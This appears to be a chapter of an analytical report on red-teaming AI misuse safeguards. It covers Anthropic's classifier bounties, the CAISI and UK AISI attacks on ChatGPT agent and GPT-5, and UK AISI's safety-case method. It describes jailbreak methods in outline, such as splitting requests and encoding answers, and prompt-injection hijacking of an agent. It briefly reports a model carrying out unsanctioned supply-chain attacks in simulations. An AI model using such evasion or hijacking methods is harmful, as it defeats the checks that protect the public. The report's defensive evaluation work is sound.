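To decide what counted as an answer, the team first put each question to a model without safeguards and had a language model turn the responses into a rubric of expected points. Another model then marked the attackers' answers, which earned money if they scored at least half as much as the average unguarded response. Participants had more help than real attackers usually get, because they knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

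None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

Sharma and colleagues used that best result to estimate how much the filters would slow down a real project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The team presents this model only as an illustration. In practice, an attacker can retry a failed step, and a trick that works on one step will tend to work on similar ones.

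Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading rubric than by getting past the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points through their length. The scores therefore probably overstate the number of dangerous answers. But a rubric that attackers can fool this way may also misjudge a short answer containing the one detail that matters.

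One report did seem to contain answers to every question. The output filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. The team did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. That is a fair judgment of the classifier but too lenient on the product, since the attacker got the text and an auditor would have recorded a failure in operation.

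The prototype's biggest drawback was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. The bounty showed that a very strict filter can resist paid attackers for a long time, but it left open whether a usable filter could.

### The automated test of a usable version

For the second test, the team built new filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. These covered only chemical weapons and guarded a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To reduce false alarms, the team greatly lengthened the list of allowed content and reset the cut-offs.

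The team tested this version with prepared attacks instead of human attackers. It built attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions by combining published jailbreaks, tricks from its own red-teaming, and changes to the text such as translation. It discarded attacks that failed even against a model with no refusal training. From the rest, it set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques it had not used to vary the training examples.

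The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%, and no single way of altering the text got answers to all ten questions. The standard for success was lower than in the bounty. An answer had to cover a quarter of the topics in an unguarded response, including at least two harmful ones, and a final model had to confirm that the answer addressed the question.

Only the filters changed, so the comparison isolates their effect. But the attacks were a fixed test set. The success rate is also calculated per attempt, so "fewer than 5%" could still mean as many as 284 successful attacks.

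The team measured the drawbacks of the same version. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the filters increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

| | Bounty programme | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters** | Prototype, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Later version, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku |
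| **Subject** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| **Attacks** | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | 5,681 prepared attempts |
| **Result** | No report answered all ten questions | Success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| **Refusals** | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

In January 2025, no single filter had both survived thousands of hours of attack and refused almost nobody. The closest thing to a link between the two tests is a replay, in which Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on several set-ups. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary refusal training and 0.5% against the prototype. Filters built with the later method let even fewer through, while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. As with OpenAI's replay of GAO's prompts, the weakness is that the attackers had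 aimed at a different system.

Anthropic also ran a public challenge after the paper first appeared. The paper's finding that nobody achieved a universal jailbreak applies only to the invited programme.

### The 2026 filters

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by attacking the two-filter design and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could get a request past the input filter by scattering it in pieces through a longer text. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output filter, which did not receive the question, could not interpret it.

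Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one of these attacks and to 49% under another. An attacker would get worse advice, though the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

To fix this, the team built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of filters. To reduce that, the team added a first filter that needs less computing, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier. A false alarm from the first filter only triggers a second check, so that filter can be set to flag more traffic.

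In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe. This is a simple weighted sum of the numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(second filter)

The pair works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

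Anthropic ran a bounty on each design, this time with eight questions. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of them in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
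| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and exploiting it did not get the model to answer all eight questions. Outsiders have broken several of the other versions since the first paper, some of them with universal jailbreaks. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

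The vulnerability counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the final design is the most robust they tested. Assuming that attempts are independent, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time if the final design were no better than the old pair, and nearly half the time if it were only as good as the exchange classifier. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

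The reductions in computing and refusals are much better established. The final design uses about one twenty-ninth as much computing as the old pair. The paper's headline comparison sets its 0.05% refusal rate against the 0.38% from 2025, but the old pair's rate in the table was already down to 0.073%. The final design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. The team measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where a new filter scores live requests without acting on them. This is a good way to count false alarms before they affect customers.

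### Strict rules, set by the developer

These programmes included several things that most tests of AI filters leave out. Payment depended on a definition of success, so the team could not quietly change that definition after seeing the results. The attackers could adapt, had money at stake and knew the design, which is close to the kind of test Nasr and colleagues call for. Anthropic measured both missed attacks and refused requests, and it published the embarrassing 44% figure alongside the favourable results.

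Anthropic paid participants in the first programme a modest $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Participants could collect their reward once they got an answer half as detailed as an unguarded one, so they had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

None of this testing was independent. Anthropic chose the participants and the questions, had models write and apply the marking scheme, and decided that the 128-token fault did not count. Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works at Anthropic. Government institutes in the UK and the United States have also attacked versions of the system, but the figures above come from Anthropic's own programmes. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, because working filters let it sell more capable models.

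The detailed rules and disclosed faults make the results more believable than a claim of safety alone. An outside body could remove much of the remaining doubt without running the whole programme. It would need to choose the questions, keep them from the filter's developers, and mark the answers without knowing which version of the filter was used.

### Where to set the cut-off

The prototype and the usable version differed partly in how suspicious a request had to look before the filter blocked it. Here is the effect of moving that cut-off on a single filter, with invented numbers:

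| Block if the score is above | Attacks missed, out of 1,000 | Everyday requests blocked, out of 100,000 | Virologists' questions blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 400 |

Changing the cut-off cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Reducing both requires a better filter, such as one that reads the question and the answer together.

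To choose a cut-off, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the filters could wrongly block at most 5% of single messages and add at most half a percentage point to refusals in longer conversations. They set a similar limit of five percentage points for OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Within those limits, they picked the cut-offs that caught the most attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared filters, they set most of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so that differences in missed attacks reflected the quality of the filters and not their strictness.

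Neither method settles how many false alarms are acceptable. One way to think about it is to put a cost on each kind of error. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful one and *F* the cost of refusing a harmless one, blocking makes sense when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed weapons request is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The filter should then block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and nearly all the people it blocks will be innocent. For weapons that could kill thousands, even that ratio may be too low. But the formula assumes that *F*, the harm of a wrongful refusal, is the same for everyone, and a refusal that mildly annoys a student could delay a scientist trying to contain a disease.

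### Disease researchers and hantavirus

That appears to have happened in 2026. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The article is a brief, second-hand account based on Wall Street Journal reporting. It gives no date, model or number of people, and it does not specify whether a filter stopped the researchers or the model itself declined, so the incident cannot be counted as a measured failure of the Constitutional Classifiers.

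The outbreak was presumably the one on a cruise ship that spring. According to the Los Angeles Times article *The CDC is not even a player* (2026), a passenger fell ill in early April and three people died. Tests first identified hantavirus on 2 May, and US officials confirmed late on 8 May that a CDC team was going to meet the ship. In a week like that, losing even a few hours to getting around a refusal could matter.

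An unverified forum post from the same month is more specific. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filters paused the chat and offered to continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model.

An overall refusal rate can hide this kind of failure. A rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks only one request in 2,000. But if one request in 1,000 came from a scientist working on dangerous pathogens, the filter could block half of those requests and nothing else and still have that rate. False alarms do seem to fall unevenly, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. A useful test would therefore report false alarms among biologists and chemists separately.

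Loosening the filter for everyone who sounds like a scientist would not work either. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that Anthropic's biological classifiers flagged in May 2026. The user, who had ties to a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Vaccine research often uses the same methods, so the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose.

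Knowing who is asking helps more. Anthropic lets some users work without these classifiers after staff have checked their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. For those users, an access control replaces the filter. Testers can check that control against a rule: every exempt account must belong to someone who passed the checks, and the exemption must end when that person leaves the job. An agency such as the CDC would need to complete the vetting before an outbreak.

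Anthropic has since adjusted its biology safeguards for everyone else. On Claude Fable 5, a newer model, a flagged biology question sends the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. Most of its examples are everyday tasks, such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. In September, Leong still described Fable 5's safeguards as rejecting dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), so the update may have helped patients and students more than virologists.

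An 85% drop could mean that the filter has become better at recognising harmless questions or that it has become more lenient. To find out which, a tester would run the same attacks against the old and new versions, then give skilled attackers time to try to get past the new one. If the new version missed no more attacks than the old, the improvement would be real.

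## Government testers with inside access: ChatGPT agent in 2025

Anthropic ran the bounty programmes on its filters itself. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also described how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had attacked their controls, using material that ordinary customers could not see. CAISI is a part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until that year. According to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the US institute's agreements with the two companies gave it access to new models before and after release.

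The fullest account concerns ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025.

### Between a web page and the user's accounts

ChatGPT agent did tasks for people on its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that it could click through websites, run code and read a user's Gmail. If a site needed a password, the user took over the agent's browser, logged in and handed control back. The login could last for later visits because the browser kept its cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise someone, unless the user deleted them. Anyone who gained control of that browser could therefore act as the user on every site where the user was still logged in.

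The obvious way in was prompt injection. A web page might contain invisible text telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the product's safety testing, lists these protections among others:

- OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages.
- Automated monitors and filters looked for injections.
- The agent asked the user to confirm before it did things like buying goods or sending email.
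- On sensitive sites, such as a bank, "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.
- The terminal, where the agent ran code, could make only a few kinds of network request.
- ChatGPT's memory was off, so an attacker could not extract anything from it.

The terminal restriction is a rule, but OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation, so an agent under an attacker's control might not ask.

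OpenAI tested several of these protections separately. The model ignored 99.5% of planted instructions in artificial examples for its text browser, and 95% in its visual browser. It resisted only 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first, compared with 75% of the latter for an earlier OpenAI agent built on the o3 model. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of critical cases such as payments. The injection scores cover the model alone, so they don't measure how often an attack would get past all the protections.

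### Two flaws that looked useless

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped its team understand how OpenAI had built the system. The team, which included specialists in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

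CAISI at first thought that other security measures in the product would prevent anyone from exploiting the flaws. It then got past those measures by combining the software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that takes over an agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

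OpenAI does not give the number of attempts, so the margin of error around 50% is unknown. Still, a 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But attempts are not always independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an earlier experiment in which the average success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed almost every time.

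The speed of the repair is impressive, but OpenAI does not report whether CAISI attacked the product again afterwards.

### Controls that fail together

A tester who examined only the software or only the model would have missed the full attack. The software had two flaws that a tester would reasonably have judged harmless without also examining the model. Testing the model alone would have revealed that planted text could sometimes hijack it, which OpenAI's own scores already showed.

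The usual case for layers is that an attacker has to beat all of them. For two controls, A and B, the chance that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If two controls each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second, 5% get past both, and the second control adds nothing. Testing each control separately can't distinguish these cases, because each control misses 5% either way.

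The flaws in CAISI's case were harmless only as long as other protections held, so "unexploitable" was a conditional finding. Testers can record, next to every flaw they dismiss, which control is supposed to make it harmless, then assume that control has failed and test again. The six protections listed above form 15 pairs, few enough to test each pair with both disabled, but only the developer can switch most of them off.

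### UK AISI and the biology safeguards

OpenAI did switch off some controls for UK AISI, which was testing a different set of protections, those meant to stop users from getting help with biological weapons. The model was trained to refuse such requests. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and passed it to a monitor, a reasoning model that judged whether the content was dangerous. Software and staff also reviewed conversations and banned offenders.

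Here too, OpenAI had scores for the separate parts. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from biology experts. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related material, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a set of hard cases. OpenAI measured the classifier and the monitor on different material, so multiplying their scores would not show how much the two catch together, and testers had to attack the whole system to find out how well it held up.

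UK AISI began doing so in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before reaching a verdict
- set-ups with selected protections disabled, including the system that bans accounts.

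Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, the testers found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI says it patched them all. The wider collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain parts of its classifiers. Some of the vulnerabilities were configuration errors that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Improving the classifier would not have fixed these errors, and testers could not have found them by feeding prompts straight to the classifier.

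UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged their output, but one jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the model's system card.

OpenAI argues that a real attacker would have set off many warnings while developing that jailbreak and would eventually have lost the account. During earlier red-teaming of ChatGPT agent, it sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every active tester was queued for urgent human review, and staff banned their accounts. This test gives OpenAI's argument some support, but OpenAI does not report how long the bans took or whether any testers tried to hide by spreading their work across accounts. UK AISI worked with bans disabled, so its success does not show whether a ban would have come in time.

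### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to the Constitutional Classifiers. Both institutes tested several versions, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could get an attack working on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added protection. They also received details of the classifiers' design, a list of known vulnerabilities, the specific requests that the policy prohibits and the classifiers' scores for each attack. Anthropic and the institutes were in touch every day at critical times, whereas OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week.

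The testers found that inserting false statements into a request or disguising it in various ways could get it past early versions of the filters. They also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Another universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters could not detect them. Anthropic decided to restructure the safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. Cunningham and colleagues later cited similar weaknesses as the reason for building a filter that checks the question and answer together, so the government tests may have contributed to that design.

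Anthropic's account covers more kinds of attack than OpenAI's but gives no numbers, such as jailbreak counts, success rates or repair times. Both institutes attacked Anthropic's filters in depth, while at OpenAI, UK AISI did the most detailed work on biology and CAISI carried out the published attack on the agent.

### What each kind of access adds

If GAO's auditors had had access to the filters' scores, they might have learnt why parts of their chats disappeared. Each kind of access lets testers answer a different question and has its own drawback.

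| What the tester has | What it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Whether an outsider can get harmful help from the product on sale | The tester rarely knows which control failed, and a ban can end the test |
| Early versions | Weaknesses that the developer can repair before launch | The released version may be different |
| A model without guardrails | How harmful an unblocked answer would be, and whether a jailbreak makes answers worse | The tester has to keep a dangerous model secure |
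| Filter scores or the monitor's reasoning | How close a failed attack came, and what stopped it | Real attackers lack this help |
| The internal policy | Whether a bad answer broke the rules or the rules had a gap | The tester may be unable to publish the rule in question |
| Controls switched off one at a time | Whether the remaining controls work without help | Nobody uses the product in this state |

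It is hard to measure how much the access helped. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 through the developer interface. According to OpenAI, it found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. UK AISI found one that evaded every layer, but it was a different team and had months of experience with OpenAI's safeguards. To isolate the effect of access, OpenAI would have to give equally skilled teams the same amount of time and give only some of them access.

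Ordinary security research can also uncover serious flaws. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that researchers at the security firm Radware found a weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that could have exposed users' linked Gmail accounts. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

OpenAI points out that an attack found with inside help may be out of reach for a real attacker. Testers can partly check this by repeating the finished attack from an ordinary account with every control on. If it still works, outsiders could use it, even if few could have invented it.

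Some of the inside information that developers give testers is hard to verify. METR, which evaluated GPT-5 for dangerous autonomy, said that background information from OpenAI gave it much more confidence in its conclusions than in earlier evaluations. That information included OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly pressured the model during training to hide its reasoning. The PCAOB ranks asking as the weakest way to test a control, and METR could not learn much about past training by attacking the finished model.

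### Secrecy and independence

Testers with inside access have to keep much of what they learn secret. One good reason is that publishing a jailbreak for one company's product could endanger another's. In a red-teaming competition that CAISI ran with UK AISI and the firm Gray Swan, NIST found that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. But secrecy also prevents readers from checking how many questions a "universal" jailbreak covered or how serious the answers were.

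The arrangement also made the testers less independent, though this is less obvious. Both companies took part voluntarily, so they could decide what to hand over and when to stop. OpenAI supplied the biology queries that the institutes used for some of their tests. UK AISI also helped improve the safeguards before it said, according to OpenAI, that they had become substantially stronger. Financial auditors avoid judging work they helped do because they might be too generous. Neither institute sells AI models, so they have no commercial motive, but CAISI's official task includes collaborating with American developers and protecting them from security risks.

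Inside access also doesn't guarantee that testers can check the final product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on a later OpenAI model. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented UK AISI from verifying the final set-up.

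### What the institutes published themselves

Nearly every detail of the 2025 tests comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI found security issues, but it gives no figures and directs readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is similar, though it also confirms that the institute had non-public tools and details of the safeguards. These statements make it very unlikely that the companies invented the tests, but they do not confirm the 50% success rate or the one-day repair.

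OpenAI says CAISI initially considered the two flaws unexploitable, but CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that mistake to OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post and probably misread it. A first-hand account would help settle who made the mistake, which matters because a company that had dismissed a working attack on its product would need to change how it handles reports of flaws.

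The institutes do publish their own results, usually without linking them to a particular company's safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of testing and states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The report is not meant to compare named models or developers, so a buyer cannot use it to choose between them. CAISI disclosed more about its hijacking experiment. It named the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that new attacks developed with UK AISI raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on tasks the team had not used when designing the attacks. CAISI also released its improved test software, so other researchers can repeat at least the standard part of the work.

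By 2026, UK AISI was publishing findings about named models under its own name, without needing the developer to announce them. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

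## The UK AI Security Institute's method for judging safeguards

UK AISI's testers got past safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a developer cannot judge from a list of jailbreaks whether a product is safe enough to release. In 2025, the institute published two guides to making that decision. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for assessing misuse safeguards, the controls that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn test results into an estimate of risk. Three of the six people who wrote it work at UK AISI.

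### Five steps for one invented filter

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers science questions, with a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute's summary of the steps, recommends good practice and sets no pass mark. The examples of failure below are therefore inferences from the purpose of each step.

The company first states what its safeguards must achieve. UK AISI suggests starting from a rule for users, such as "users may not use the assistant to make biological weapons", and turning it into a requirement for the safeguards. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. The company might write:

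> The safeguards must prevent a person with little or no biology training, working alone with less than $30,000, from using the assistant to make a dangerous pathogen. We assume this person has an ordinary account and has not stolen the model.

Restating the usage policy isn't enough for this step, because the policy sets rules for users and contains nothing a tester can check. The requirement must also specify which attackers the safeguards should stop. Otherwise, if a professional virologist got past the filter, nobody could tell whether the safeguards had failed to meet the requirement.

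The second step is a plan that lists every safeguard in the product. UK AISI suggests three headings, which the company could fill in like this:

- System safeguards limit what a person with access can get from the model. The company trains the model to refuse and runs the biology filter on requests and answers.
- Access safeguards keep attackers out altogether. The company checks identities and bans accounts.
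- Maintenance safeguards keep the other controls working over time. The company pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the filter on them.

The plan would fail if it described the filter on the company's website but left out the interface for software developers, where the same model runs without that filter. For this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model.

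In the third step, the company documents its evidence that the safeguards work. UK AISI accepts several kinds, including attacks by people, automated attacks and fixed test sets, and considers it important that third parties gather or assess the evidence. Reporting that the filter blocked 98% of 2,000 stored prompts would not be enough, because real attackers adapt. The company would also need to record who attacked the product, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes similar items, such as how much time testers spent looking for jailbreaks.

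The next step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a filter even if nobody has changed it. The company might commit to testing the filter against new attacks every three months and after each model update, and write down which results would force it to act. It would fail this step if it tested the filter only every January and had no way to respond to a jailbreak posted in March.

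Finally, the company decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and writes a justification. UK AISI sees value in letting outsiders criticise this document and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The justification would fail if it claimed more than the tests covered, for instance if the company declared a filter effective in every language after testing it only in English.

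A company could follow all five steps and still not know how much evidence is enough. The GovAI report notes that there is no agreed method for judging whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. The example safety case is one attempt to provide such a method.

### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, an imaginary developer argues that its safeguarded assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The developer can measure harm in deaths or money per year. It already knows that the unprotected model could help attackers, so it cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

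The tests measure time. An attack success rate of 5% by attempt does not indicate whether an attacker would need an hour or a month, and time is a cost that might make someone give up. The developer measures it as follows:

1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of a real project. They keep it from the people who build the safeguards.
2. Testers try to get the information each request asks for. They can reword requests, split them up and tackle them in any order.
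3. The developer marks each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Testers learn their mark and can try again.
4. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past safeguards. It then combines these curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

Some safeguards, such as banning accounts, would disrupt this test by leaving testers less time to look for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by finding ways to get a new account past the identity checks.

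If the developer retrained the safeguards only once a day, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could rush through the whole set of requests before the next update. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, so in the test the developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

Suppose the testers of the invented biology filter took 12 days to get ten requests answered and would have lost four accounts. If replacing each account takes two days, the total is 20 days, or an average of two days per request.

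### From time to expected harm

The developer then puts this result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers try before giving up, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

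The developer calculates *R* with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the first case uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

The safeguard test supplies the link between the unprotected and the safeguarded assistant. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day with the unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, so

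*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, the attacker can reach the same chance of success but needs longer, and some attackers will give up first.

The numbers in this example are assumed. There are five attempts a year, and each successful one causes $100 million of damage. Attackers make one request a day. With the unprotected assistant, they have no chance of success in under two weeks. After that, their chance is 0.05% for each day spent, including the first two weeks. The company will accept at most $5 million of added damage a year.

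| | Share of attempts | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguards cost two days per request | Safeguards cost 20 days once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success if attacker stops after 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Success if attacker stops after 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Success if attacker stops after 180 days | 20% | 1% | 9% | 3% | 8% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.35% | 3.9% | 1.05% | 2.65% |
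| Expected damage per year | | $1.75m | $19.5m | $5.25m | $13.25m |
| Damage added by the assistant | | | $17.75m | $3.5m | $11.5m |

When safeguards add two days to every request, an attacker needs three days to do what used to take one, so 90 days of work achieves only what 30 days would have without safeguards. The assistant adds $3.5 million of expected damage a year, which is low enough for the company to release it.

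The last column uses the same test result, ten requests in 20 days, but assumes that the testers spent all 20 days finding one universal jailbreak and then had no further trouble. An attacker who works for 90 days would then have 70 days left to use the jailbreak. The added damage is $11.5 million, more than twice the limit. The developer needs the whole curve because an average time per request would hide this difference.

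### Deploy, fix or restrict

Clymer and colleagues tie the estimate to three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its limit. After release, testers keep attacking the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available, and look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to bring it down by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

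In the first version of the invented example, the company would release its assistant. If later tests produced the result in the last column, the company would have to repair the filter. If it could not do so within the month, it might limit the assistant to laboratories it had vetted, or withdraw it.

The team acknowledges that the one-month figure is arbitrary. It suits threats in which the attacker needs many weeks of help, but it would be far too long for harm that someone could cause in a few days. The team leaves these faster threats as an open problem, which is a serious gap for cyberattacks because some can be quick.

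### Paid testers and real attackers

The estimate depends on the testers being at least as good at getting past safeguards as the attackers the developer is worried about. This requirement is easier to meet here because the attackers in this safety case are novices. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and add members of the public through a bounty programme. Contractors would earn a bonus for success and lose their place if they did much worse than the others. They would own no shares in the developer, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release.

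The rules of the test also favour the testers. They can choose the easiest requests first, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. They are told how each answer scored, whereas a novice with a wrong answer might lose weeks before noticing. They also get at least the same tools and information as real attackers. Testers cannot try illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, so experts estimate the effect of those methods.

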